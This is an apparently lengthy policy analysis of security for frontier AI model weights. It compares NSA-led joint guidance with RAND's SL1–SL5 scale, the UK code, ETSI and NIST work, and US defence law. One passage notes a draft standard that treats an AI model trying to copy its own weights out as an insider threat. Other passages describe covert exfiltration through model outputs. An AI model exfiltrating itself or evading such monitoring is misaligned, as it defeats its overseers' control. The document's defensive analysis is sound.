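- all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems
- fewer people with access
- interfaces that make it hard to copy the weights out
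- a programme against insider threats
- several layers of defence, in case one fails
- tests by outside experts who imitate realistic attackers
- confidential computing, to protect the weights in use

NSA and its partners cover most of this list in some form, but they don't tell deployers to centralise copies of the weights or use confidential computing. They recommend monitoring and two-person control against insiders, but not a wider insider-threat programme.

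For SL5, RAND described two ways to store the weights. One is a network with no connection to the outside world. No more than 50 GB may leave it per month in any form, and several people must approve each removal. The other is a tamper-proof device, similar to a hardware security module (HSM), that runs the model internally and cannot output the weights. RAND knew of no such device, but it expected developers to need them to serve customers, and to need isolated networks for training and much of their research.

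The rest of the SL5 list includes armed guards, a ban on anyone working with the system alone, personal protection for key staff, and safeguards equivalent to those for the most sensitive US classified information. RAND also asks for eight independent layers of security, up from two at SL3 and four at SL4. A layer counts as independent only if the security team believes it would hold after all the others had failed. RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible". It said that reaching SL5 would probably take help from the national security community and that development might take about five years.

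### The deployment sheet on RAND's scale

The mapping below gives the RAND level at which each of the sheet's controls, or something close to it, first appears. The author made it by comparing the two texts, and it does not come from RAND or the agencies.

| Control in the 2024 deployment sheet | RAND level | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Access control for weights | SL1 | RAND adds caps on the number of people at SL3 |
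| Encryption in transit | SL1 | Little difference |
| Encryption at rest, keys in an HSM | SL2 | RAND accepts any key management system, so the sheet is slightly stricter |
| Phishing-resistant authentication | SL2 | RAND also asks for hardware keys |
| Log storage that nobody can alter | SL2 | RAND moves this protection into hardware at SL4 |
| External audits and penetration tests | SL2 | At SL3, RAND wants an elite team with employee credentials and access to the code |
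| Regular patching | SL1 to SL3 | RAND sets deadlines, from two weeks at SL1 to two days for critical updates on personal devices at SL3 |
| Zero trust | SL1 to SL4 | RAND raises the required maturity at each level; the agencies name none |
| Two-person control | SL3 | RAND applies it to sensitive code and to new copies, and to all work with the system at SL5 |
| Behaviour analytics | SL3 | RAND adds manual checks of a sample |
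| Monitoring for distillation | SL3 | RAND also wants the system to block such queries |
| Hardened interfaces to weights | SL3 | RAND rules out direct read access, even for authorised staff |
| Separate enclave for weights | SL3 to SL4 | RAND asks for dedicated machines at SL3 and physical separation at SL4 |
| Ongoing compromise assessments of devices with privileged access | SL4 | Close match |
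| Disabling unneeded communication hardware | SL4 | Close match, but only "as feasible" in the sheet |
| Protection from emanations and side channels | SL4 to SL5 | RAND asks only for simple measures at SL4 |
| Weights stored in an HSM | SL5 | RAND's version would also have to run the model |

A few controls don't fit RAND's scale. RAND has no direct equivalent for attribute-based access or privileged access workstations, though at SL4 it calls for every device with sensitive access to run a stripped-down system. Hashes, rollbacks and backups mainly protect integrity and availability, which RAND mostly leaves out.

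The agencies' firmest instructions match SL2. Monitoring and two-person control belong to SL3, and the hardware suggestions belong to SL4 and above. But a system's level depends on which controls it lacks as well as on its best ones. RAND warns that heavy spending against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. A deployer who followed the whole sheet would probably keep out amateurs and most opportunistic professionals, and would make a crime group work much harder. The deployer could not claim SL3, because the sheet omits several of RAND's requirements for that level.

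RAND expects a company at SL2 to prevent or search for copies of the weights that break its rules. At SL3, it allows the weights in only a few centrally managed places. No more than 20 people may be able to make a copy, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each one. RAND also suggests limits of 50 people for direct access on an isolated network and 100 for access through an interface that restricts output. NSA and its partners give no number for either people or copies.

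The agencies also say nothing about vetting staff. At SL3, RAND recommends background checks on all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights. At SL4, it adds vetting of investors and a reliability programme modelled on a US government one. This gap looks more serious than any of the sheet's technical ones. The agencies recommend protection from emanations attacks, which RAND gives a 40% to 60% chance of success when the attacker is a top state. They recommend nothing against a top state's agent applying for a job, which RAND gives more than an 80% chance. One possible excuse is that many of NSA's intended readers are defence contractors whose staff already hold government clearances, but a frontier developer can't assume that about its own staff.

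The agencies also do not discuss how to choose hardware, though they tell deployers to examine the suppliers of models and data and to install updates from hardware vendors. RAND's recommendations on choosing hardware start at SL3, where it excludes manufacturers with a record of alleged espionage. At SL4 it calls for an audit of the source code in every device, and it names network cards and AI chips as particularly large gaps. By SL5, a company should buy only from suppliers that a body such as the national security community has vetted and recommended.

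### What a limit on outgoing data buys

The last major omission is a limit on how fast data can leave. Stealing a 1 TB file takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, but about 9.3 days if transfers are limited to 10 megabits per second. The longer time gives a security team a chance to notice the transfer, investigate and cut the connection, though it doesn't help a company that checks its logs only once a month.

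RAND proposes much tighter limits. For researchers at SL3 who run their own code on the weights, it suggests a total output below 1% of the file's size per year and gives 400 kilobytes per hour as an example. At SL4, it extends the limit to every continuous connection out of the protected area, with 5% per year as an example. It also calls for enforcing the SL4 limit with hardware such as low-bandwidth cables, which an intruder cannot change remotely as they could a software setting.

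But a thief doesn't need the whole file. RAND notes that a model still works decently with its weights rounded to 4 bits, and that a quarter of the weights might be enough in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. It therefore advises companies to treat the file as at least ten times smaller than it is. The table shows how this changes the result for a model with a trillion 8-bit weights.

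| Limit on outgoing data | Full file, 1 TB | 4-bit copy, 500 GB | Cautious assumption, 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 13 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 4.6 days | 22 hours |
| 50 GB per year (5% of 1 TB) | 20 years | 10 years | 2 years |
| 10 GB per year (1% of 1 TB) | 100 years | 50 years | 10 years |
| 400 kilobytes per hour | 285 years | 143 years | 29 years |

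At 10 megabits per second, compression reduces the warning time from more than a week to less than a day. Under the yearly limits, even the smallest copy takes so long to steal that the model will probably be out of date by the time the thief has it.

The cap on the number of accounts matters as much as the output limit on each one, because an intruder could combine their allowances. RAND suggests that each approved researcher might have 1 GB of output per month, with a cap of perhaps 50 accounts. A single dishonest researcher would need 83 years to take 1 TB. An intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need 20 months, or two months for a 100 GB copy.

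A patient thief can stay below the limit and hide stolen data among the model's ordinary answers, so the volume of traffic looks normal. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking the model's output for hidden data. The check is meant to make a covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours, and so help a company move from SL3 to SL4.

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about rate limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The effect of a limit may depend largely on what the protected system is for. A limit of 50 GB per year allows about 1,600 bytes per second. At roughly 4.5 bytes of text per token, that is about 350 tokens per second, enough for about seven users receiving 50 each. This could suit a research server, but a public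 service would need very many separate systems, each with its own copy of the weights and its own allowance. A thief who controlled 20 of them could take a different twentieth of the file from each and have the whole file in a year.

### Where frontier developers stand

No developer publishes enough detail for outsiders to determine its level. In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3, with perhaps a few beginning SL4. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that nobody had stated it publicly. If she is right, most frontier developers could not yet rely on stopping a capable crime group or a determined employee.

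*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is less specific but reaches a similar conclusion, that security varies across the industry and may be insufficient against sophisticated attackers. Some developers commit to protecting their weights from crime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others have made no public commitment. The report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, because victims may not notice a theft and have reasons not to disclose one. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing news reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

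Opinions differ on the security level developers should reach. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's framework that calls for security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2" once a model could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The framework also says that a leak of such a model could be highly damaging. SL2 therefore seems too low, because it does not cover insiders or organised crime. For a model that could automate AI research, the framework recommends SL4 but stresses that the whole field would have to adopt it.

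Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, set a higher goal for a similar case. They want any developer approaching fully automated AI research to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Their draft puts all systems that touch the most capable models' weights into enclaves inside a network with no external connections. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth should keep the weights in even if every other measure fails. The draft also classes an AI model that tries to copy itself out as a type of insider threat, which RAND's attacker classes do not cover. It does not yet include specific measures against that threat.

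A former NSA cybersecurity director and security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft. Their listing in the acknowledgements doesn't imply that they endorse it, and their contribution is not evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic will adopt it.

### The objections

SL5 would slow research, as the draft's supporters admit. Under the bandwidth limit, a company might be unable to train one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that it could exchange updates between sites once a day on encrypted disks. Lower levels would hinder research too. RAND found that many popular tools for debugging and studying a model's internals need full access to the weights, which SL3 rules out. Common machine-learning platforms probably would not pass SL4's software review, because they depend on so much outside code.

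The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some told RAND that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND proposes giving researchers better interfaces, so that many people can use the weights but few can copy them. This seems the most promising compromise, but it requires someone to build the interfaces and researchers to accept them.

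A developer that bears these costs alone may fall behind its rivals. The framework's demand that the whole field adopt level 4 is a reasonable response, but it also gives each developer an excuse to wait for the others.

RAND's experts disagreed about whether any company could withstand a leading state. One held that no system could ever be a significant hurdle to a top-priority operation, while another thought the SL3 measures were enough against everyone. RAND itself judged in 2024 that standard products and methods could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined, capable state. *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that developers also lack the classified threat intelligence that governments have. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting of staff can ever be sufficient without government involvement, and they find that current AI chips fall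 short of what SL5 requires. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* still ranked protection from top-tier adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security, and proposed new hardware to enforce it.

Although this doubt is a good reason not to promise SL5, it hardly justifies stopping at SL2. A state has limited staff for its most ambitious operations, so a company that can withstand all lesser attacks is much safer than one that any competent criminal can steal from.

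### The case for a general baseline

NSA and its partners could reply that most victims don't lose their data to a team of a thousand specialists. They align the sheet with CISA's performance goals, which target the most common and damaging threats. Attackers with better tools still use simple methods when those work. RAND's scores support this focus on common threats. Deceiving employees or exploiting unpatched software gives even an amateur a 40% to 60% chance of progress against an ordinary company, and gives a state a chance of more than 80%.

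One of RAND's examples is the breach of the password manager LastPass, which began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer. A fix had been available for more than two years. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that modern, well-run security foundations are important. A company can't operate the more advanced controls without them. The agencies' general advice is therefore probably a better starting point than RAND's list for SL4 for a contractor with one fine-tuned model and a small security team.

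RAND's evidence shows that attackers can succeed by exploiting ordinary weaknesses, but it doesn't show what share of thefts happen that way. Public cases also give a skewed picture. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND's scores put nine of the 38 attacks beyond amateurs, professionals and crime groups but within reach of a state (RAND's own text counts eight). A developer whose weights a state badly wants has to prepare for those attacks too.

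RAND generally advises companies to get one level's controls working before they spend heavily on the next. But it says companies that need a high level within a few years should start early on anything that takes long to build, such as isolated networks and special hardware. The agencies could have added this advice to the sheet without making it harder for small deployers to follow.

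## From January 2025: codes, standards and company practice

The 2023 guidelines and the 2024 deployment sheet are voluntary. On 31 January 2025 the UK government took a step towards something firmer by publishing its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which builds on the 2023 guidelines. The code sets out 13 principles covering the life of an AI system, from design to disposal. The government wrote it in the form of a technical standard because it wanted the code to become one.

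### From advice to "shall"

In the code, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a possibility. The code is voluntary, but the law firm Burges Salmon points out in *The Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* that an organisation that opts in must follow every "shall". Nobody is responsible for checking whether a company that claims to follow the code meets its requirements, and the code provides for no inspections, penalties or register of adopters.

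The only provision that mentions weights states that where they could be confidential, "Developers shall put proportionate protections in place". The table compares this and related provisions with the agencies' earlier advice.

| Subject | Joint guidance | UK code | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Encryption, keys in an HSM, isolated storage, two-person control (2024) | "Proportionate protections" for confidential weights | Shall |
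| Access to models | Appropriate access controls (2023) | Review access controls and identify appropriate measures for models, data, APIs and pipelines | Shall |
| Research environments | Segregate environments that hold sensitive code or data (2023) | Dedicated environments for development and tuning, with technical separation and minimal access rights | Shall |
| Inventory | Know where AI assets are (2023) | Maintain a comprehensive inventory | Shall |
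| Hashes | Hash or sign weight files when training ends (2023) | Release hashes of model components given to others | Shall |
| Attacks through an API | Controls on the query interface (2023) | Controls such as a limit on the rate of queries | Shall |
| Extraction | Avoid unnecessary detail in outputs (2023) | Check that outputs don't let users reverse engineer non-public parts of the model | Should |

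The code uses stronger verbs than the 2024 deployment sheet, but its content on theft of the weights is weaker. The sheet gave deployers a list of measures to accept or reject. The code's term "proportionate" could mean proportionate to what the weights cost, to the harm a thief could do with them, or to the skill of the likely thief, and these can lead to very different levels of protection. A developer that let 400 employees read its best model could argue that this was proportionate, and a critic would find little in the code to rebut it.

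The hash requirement is also narrower than the original advice, because it covers only components that a developer passes to somebody else. A company doesn't have to hash a model it keeps to itself, although doing so would help it notice tampering inside its own network.

Elsewhere the UK government improved on the agencies' text. The phrase "could be confidential" excludes published weights, which the agencies' advice on protecting weights didn't do. The requirement for separate development environments, backed by technical controls, is firmer than anything in the 2023 guidelines, and it covers the environments where frontier developers keep their unreleased models. But the government justifies this requirement by the need to contain training data and doesn't mention weights there.

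### Whom the code addresses

The code defines "Developers" as organisations and individuals that create or adapt a model or system, and "System Operators" as organisations that deploy one in their own infrastructure. A company can be both. The provision on weights names only Developers.

A defence contractor that fine-tunes a public model counts as a developer, so it must protect the resulting weights. A government agency that hosts a closed model without changing it is only a system operator, so it must secure its assets in general and review its access controls, but the provision on weights does not apply to it. The 2024 deployment sheet had the opposite emphasis. The UK government put the duty on the companies that hold the original weights, but said almost nothing about how to fulfil it.

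The code could spread through contracts. It requires developers and operators that work with an outside provider to carry out due diligence, and recommends that they ensure the provider adheres to the code. It also recommends that organisations using cloud companies have contracts that support compliance with the infrastructure requirements. If enough large customers followed these recommendations, suppliers might find the voluntary code hard to refuse. But a customer that learns a supplier doesn't follow the code can still buy from it, because only the due diligence is required.

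### What the implementation guide adds

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned a guide to the code from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the IT company Kainos. Officials from the department and NCSC reviewed each version. *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* lists the 2023 guidelines and the 2024 deployment sheet among documents that can help organisations apply the code. The government does not include the sheet in the sources it lists under the code's individual principles, so the sheet is further reading in the British scheme, and organisations can meet the provisions in other ways.

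Sotiropoulos explains the provisions through four scenarios:

- an organisation that builds a chatbot on another company's model, through an API
- a software company that trains an open model further to detect fraud, and hosts the result
- a company that develops a large language model and sells access to it
- a small organisation that develops or uses an open-access language model, for example for legal work

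The scenario closest to a frontier developer is a company that sells access to its own language model. But it would fit a small start-up equally well, and the guide is also meant to be useful to charities and local councils.

Misuse of AI is outside the guide's scope, but Sotiropoulos notes that some security measures, including access control, monitoring and rate limits, could make it harder for people to use AI systems for misinformation or cyber attacks. This connects AI security with offensive use more directly than the 2024 sheet does. But his point concerns misuse of a system that its owner still controls, and most of the measures he lists would have no effect on a stolen copy.

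He also leaves out how an organisation could prove that it meets each provision, because standards bodies have their own process for that.

### The European standard

The UK government submitted the code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), a standards body based in France. In April, ETSI (2025) announced a technical specification, TS 104 223, which kept the code's 13 principles, with 72 "trackable principles" under them. On 8 December, ETSI adopted a European standard, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Its sentence on protecting weights is the same as in the British code.

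A European standard has a higher status than a technical specification because national standards bodies have to adopt it. They had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse EN 304 223 and to withdraw any national standard that conflicted with it. Estonia's version took effect on 31 December 2025, and iTeh Standards' *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026) records Slovenia's publication a week later. These deadlines bind only the standards bodies, so companies that train models are still free to ignore the standard.

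A company that claims conformity is saying that it meets every "shall" that applies to it. ETSI refers to a companion specification, TS 104 216, for guidance on evaluating systems against the provisions. An assessor could fairly easily check whether a developer has an inventory or releases hashes. The provision on weights is much harder to assess because the assessor must first decide what would be proportionate, and two assessors could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about the same developer.

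The agencies' own advice counts for little in this process. The trade association techUK, in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, describes the standard as building on the 2023 guidelines and the UK code. But ETSI lists the guidelines only among "informative" references, which nobody needs to follow to conform to the standard. It does not list the 2024 deployment sheet, which has more detailed advice on weights.

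The list includes company documents, among them Google's approach to AI security and an early version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy OpenAI uses to manage severe risks from its models. Companies evidently contribute ideas to AI security standards as well as taking ideas from them. A resemblance between a developer's practice and the standard therefore can't show on its own which came first.

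The ETSI standard does not appear to be tied to any legal requirement. Under some EU laws, a company that follows a standard listed for that purpose can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), gives "None" under directives or regulations. ETSI mentions the EU's AI Act, but mainly to explain how its own terms relate to the Act's.

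The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cyber security for the model and its physical infrastructure. This duty covers the weights, but it is separate from ETSI's standard, and a developer cannot meet it simply by citing EN 304 223.

### NIST's unfinished profiles

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on two documents that could give the advice more structure. The first, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), came out as a preliminary draft in December. It applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of security outcomes, to three tasks: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI.

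The draft therefore covers both protecting AI systems and the danger from attackers who use AI. But the section on attackers is about making organisations more resilient, which is a different task from keeping a capable model out of attackers' hands.

The comment period closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three working sessions on the profile in April and May. The project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still gives its status as "Reviewing Comments". ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence".)

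The second project is more promising for weights. NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a large catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies have to use for their information systems. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists model weights among the components the planned overlays would cover.

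The catalogue already contains most of what such an overlay would need. One control requires two people to approve an action, another covers encryption of stored information, and a third aims to prevent exfiltration across a network boundary. Many controls leave blanks for an organisation to fill in, such as how often it must review something, and an overlay can fill them. NIST could specify, for instance, that two people must approve every new copy of a model's weights and that somebody must review the list of approvers every quarter. The 2024 deployment sheet lacks figures of this kind.

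NIST plans overlays for five uses: adapting generative models, fine-tuning predictive models, running a single AI agent, running several agents together, and developing AI. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, the overlay for developers would link the catalogue to an earlier NIST publication on secure development, which identifies the parts of a model most critical for security.

The most recent overlay text on the project page is an annotated outline from January 2026 for predictive AI, meaning systems that do things like screen job applications or assess credit. The overlay most relevant to a frontier developer is still only planned. Even when it is finished, private organisations will be able to adopt "as many – or as few" suggestions as they like, in NIST's words. Federal agencies already use the catalogue, so the overlays are more likely to affect their systems first.

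### The requirement for defence suppliers

Congress went further than any of these bodies in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025. Section 1513, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for AI that the department acquires, and then to change the procurement rules so that contractors must follow it.

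The definition of the technology to protect includes "numerical parameters (including model weights)", source code, development data, and details of the methods and algorithms used to build the system. The 2024 deployment sheet contained little about protecting such methods. The framework must also cover insider threats and theft.

Congress required security to be proportional to the risk to national security or foreign policy if someone steals the technology or tampers with it. The framework must give priority to the most capable systems that attackers are likely to want, and its strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems. Congress therefore tied protection to capability, which the 2024 deployment sheet did not do.

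The section applies to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI under an agreement with the department, which could include a frontier developer that sells it a model or a cloud company that stores the file. But the section covers only systems the department has acquired, and their components. If a developer has sold the department one model and is training a better one, the unreleased model is outside the definition, at least until the department buys it. The developer may protect both models in the same way if they share a network, but the section doesn't require it to.

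The department must also weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. This requirement may keep the rules practical, but it also gives suppliers an argument against every expensive measure.

The main weakness of Section 1513 is timing. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that the section sets no deadline for the framework or the contract requirements, and only required a progress report to Congress by 16 June 2026. The Washington Examiner commentary *Binders won't stop bullets*, written after that date, said the important question was what the framework would do, rather than whether the department would report on it.

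The department is supposed to build on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), its programme for checking that contractors protect sensitive information. According to Crowell & Moring, CMMC started with the defence act for fiscal year 2020 and was finalised only in autumn 2025. If the AI requirements took as long, they would reach contracts in late 2031.

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the second phase of CMMC, due to start that November, and began a review to reduce the burden of compliance, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. In that phase, many more contracts would have required a certificate from an outside assessor. The suspension does not repeal Section 1513, but it affects the programme that Congress expected the department to use.

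Two neighbouring sections govern the department's own conduct and impose no rules directly on suppliers. Section 1512 requires a department-wide policy on securing AI against risks such as data poisoning and unauthorised access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* gives 31 August as the deadline for a report on threats and security measures. Section 1533 creates a team to write a framework for assessing AI models, including their security requirements.

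S.4656, a Senate bill pending in the U.S. Congress, is more specific about frontier developers. It would define a covered contractor as one that develops or provides a frontier model to the department under certain contracts, and would count theft or exfiltration of model weights as a "covered incident".

### What frontier developers say they do

The companies with the most valuable weights have mostly described their security in their own documents. Anthropic gave one of the fuller public accounts in May 2025, when it activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for its model Claude Opus 4. The company said it had more than 100 security controls, meant mainly to protect against sophisticated non-state attackers. Two people had to authorise access to the weights, and employees' computers could run only approved software.

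Anthropic also introduced what it called preliminary limits on outbound bandwidth from the environments that hold the weights. It reasoned that the large size of the file could help the defender. RAND had recommended such limits a year earlier.

Shortly before the activation, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 has to stop. Two-person authorisation still makes theft harder for an employee acting alone, but the company no longer promised that the standard would stop a skilled insider. The exception is significant because the people who work with the weights every day are best placed to get round the controls.

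OpenAI described its research infrastructure in June 2024, less than two months after the deployment sheet. It said that several people had to approve anyone's access to the storage for research weights, that the storage had a private network connection, and that the research environment could send traffic only to listed internet addresses. Unlike a bandwidth limit, such a list does not restrict how fast data can leave, so a thief who takes over an approved destination can send data there at full speed.

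OpenAI and Google DeepMind both treat what a thief could do with a model as a reason to protect its weights. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger security for models that reach a "High" level of dangerous capability, including in cyber security. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security levels from RAND's scale for particular capabilities, including offensive cyber capability.

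The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the conditions for ASL-3, is direct evidence that the company used the joint guidance, or at least intended to. It lists existing guidance that Anthropic's security should align with where appropriate, including *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, RAND's report on weights and NIST's control catalogue. OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not appear to cite the joint documents in their 2025 frameworks.

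Even Anthropic's citation shows only that the company considered the sheet relevant, not which controls came from it. Its requirement that two people authorise access to weights closely resembles the agencies' two-person control, but RAND recommends something similar. Anthropic also presented the measure as established practice at other security-conscious organisations, and banks and armed forces used such rules long before language models existed. The sheet doesn't include bandwidth limits, so Anthropic's can't have come from it.

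All three companies revise these policies often, and each version is the company's own account. Outsiders can use the policies to establish what a developer promised on a given date, but not whether an engineer could have copied the weights at the time.

### The evidence of uptake

The UK government published its code alongside the results of a consultation held from May to August 2024. In that consultation, 80% of respondents endorsed the government's plan for a code and a standard, and support for individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. People who answer a government consultation on AI security are not a representative sample, and supporting a principle is much easier than implementing it.

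A survey of actual practice would need narrower questions, such as whether a company encrypts its weights, how many people can copy them, and which document it followed. No public survey of this kind seems to exist for any of the joint documents. There also seems to be no published audit of a frontier developer against the 2024 deployment sheet or EN 304 223. Companies may well have commissioned private audits, but they would have good reason not to publish them in full.

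Procurement offers the clearest test because a contract clause is written and enforceable. Congress named NIST's 800 series and CMMC as sources for the framework under Section 1513, but not the Five Eyes documents. The department can also draw on the 2024 sheet, which is plausible because NSA is part of the department. The statute names model weights, but until the department issues the framework, no contract requirement under the statute specifies how defence suppliers must protect them.

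## May 2025: the AI data security sheet and what it leaves out about weights

On 22 May 2025 NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center released the 2025 data sheet, which builds on the 2024 deployment sheet. NSA and its partners wanted organisations to protect the data they use to train and run AI systems, so that results stay accurate and sensitive records stay private. At 22 pages, the 2025 sheet is twice as long as the 2024 one and often more exact, but it contains nothing about protecting a finished model from theft.

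The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, and they name defence contractors, owners of National Security Systems, US civilian federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The audience is wider than that of the 2024 sheet, which excluded organisations that only use systems deployed by others. A hospital that calls a model through an API may now be an intended reader, although it holds no weights. In its announcement, NSA (2025) singled out system owners and administrators in the defence sector, while CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* lists all four groups. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) says its web edition is for government, infrastructure and large organisations. None of the three mentions frontier developers as an audience.

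The sheet covers three risks. The first is the data supply chain, because organisations often train models on data that third parties collected. The second is maliciously modified or "poisoned" data, which an attacker has planted or altered to change how a model behaves. The third is data drift, a change over time in the data that a working system receives, for example when the program supplying it switches from miles to kilometres. Drift has little to do with protecting weights, except that organisations correct it by retraining, which produces a new set of weights to protect.

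### "Model parameters" and the missing word

The word "weight" does not appear in the sheet. The agencies do use "model parameters", which here means much the same thing, in three places:

- They recommend signing the datasets used in training, fine-tuning and other processes that affect model parameters.
- They recommend cleaning data before any process that adjusts model parameters.
- They recommend securing training pipelines so that nobody can tamper with datasets or model parameters.

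The first two only indicate which data need care. The third concerns the parameters themselves, but the danger is that somebody changes them during training rather than copies them. The agencies also mention insider threats, again because an insider might modify the data. They explain model inversion but not model extraction.

NSA may have meant to cover weight theft elsewhere. In 2024, Industrial Cyber's *New NSA guidance identifies need to update AI systems* listed data security and model security as separate topics in the centre's planned series. That division would be reasonable, but it left the 2024 sheet more useful than the 2025 one for protecting weights from theft.

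### Whether weights count as data

A deployer could argue that the data sheet covers weights anyway, because weights are a file of numbers. The agencies' definition of data security covers "data resources", and their concern is the resources used to develop, test and operate an AI system. A model can't operate without its weights, so a literal reading includes them. The agencies also want to protect proprietary data, which plainly includes closed weights.

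The 2024 sheet supports this reading. In it, NSA and its partners called for measures against theft of sensitive data, and just after that told deployers to encrypt sensitive information such as weights.

But elsewhere in the 2025 sheet the agencies treat data and models as different things. Their table of an AI system's life cycle has separate entries for "Data & Input" and "AI Model". They describe models as derived from training data and refer to "third-party data and/or foundation models" (a foundation model is a general model that others adapt for their own uses). Some of their measures also make no sense for weights, such as searching for near-duplicate records or replacing names with realistic invented ones.

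The argument is therefore a good reason to apply the advice to weights, but weak evidence that the agencies intended it to cover them. A security manager could cite the argument when asking for better encryption, though an auditor would have little basis for faulting an organisation that read the sheet as advice about datasets.

### What the practices would do for a weight file

The agencies recommend ten practices. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* notes that these are not specific to AI and could protect many kinds of sensitive data. Six of them include measures that would help protect a weight file.

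| Measure | 2024 deployment sheet | 2025 data sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | No scheme | Sort data by sensitivity and the protection they need |
| Encryption | At rest and in transit, no algorithm named | AES-256 as the usual standard; encryption during processing too |
| Storage | Vault, restricted zone or HSM, no certification named | Certified devices that comply with FIPS 140-3 |
| Signatures | No standard named | Quantum-resistant signatures, FIPS 204 and 205 |
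| Protection during computation | Containers and virtual machines | Secure enclaves |
| Deletion | Irretrievable, no method named | Cryptographic erasure, block erasure or overwriting |

Under the classification practice, a contractor that fine-tuned a model on aircraft maintenance records could give the weights the same classification as the records. That would be sensible, because a thief might be able to extract the records from the weights. The agencies also suggest that a system's output should generally have the same classification as its input.

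The rule would work badly for a frontier model trained largely on public text. If weights inherited the classification of their training data, some of the most valuable weights in the world would count as barely sensitive. A developer would need to classify them by what they cost to produce or what the model can do, but the agencies discuss neither approach.

AES-256 is a cipher with a 256-bit key, so an attacker trying every key would have 2²⁵⁶ to test. A quantum computer could in theory reduce the search to about 2¹²⁸ steps, or 3.4 × 10³⁸. At a billion billion steps per second, the search would still take about ten trillion years, which is why the agencies consider the cipher resistant to quantum computers.

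The sheet's advice on data in transit is less careful. The sheet recommends TLS "with AES-256 or post-quantum encryption", as if either were enough. When two machines open a TLS connection, they first agree on a key and then use a cipher such as AES to encrypt the data. A large quantum computer could break the usual methods of agreeing on the key, and AES-256 does not prevent that. An eavesdropper could therefore record a transfer of weights now and decrypt it years later. By then the model would probably be obsolete, but the personal or military records it was trained on might still be sensitive.

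FIPS 140-3 is a US government standard for cryptographic hardware and software. It has four levels, and the agencies say that Level 3, as defined in the standard's previous edition, gives robust protection. This level is unrelated to RAND's SL3. A Level 3 device must erase the unprotected keys inside it when someone opens its case. A certificate would let deployers compare hardware security modules, which the 2024 sheet gave them no way to do. But it would not protect against an intruder who controls an authorised server.

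The agencies recommend quantum-resistant signatures because a quantum computer could work out the private key behind an ordinary signature and use it to forge others. They want the original data signed, and each revision signed by the person who made it. This advice covers datasets but not the weights that training produces, although the 2023 guidelines had already recommended hashing or signing weight files. If the contractor extended the practice to weights, each fine-tuned version would carry an engineer's signature, and a server could refuse any file without one.

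The 2025 sheet's most important addition for weights is probably its recommendation of secure enclaves that protect sensitive information during computation. Davis Wright Tremaine interprets these as isolated areas of a processor, whereas an enclave in the 2024 sheet was a separate part of the network. If that interpretation is right, the agencies were recommending something close to confidential computing, which the 2024 sheet left out.

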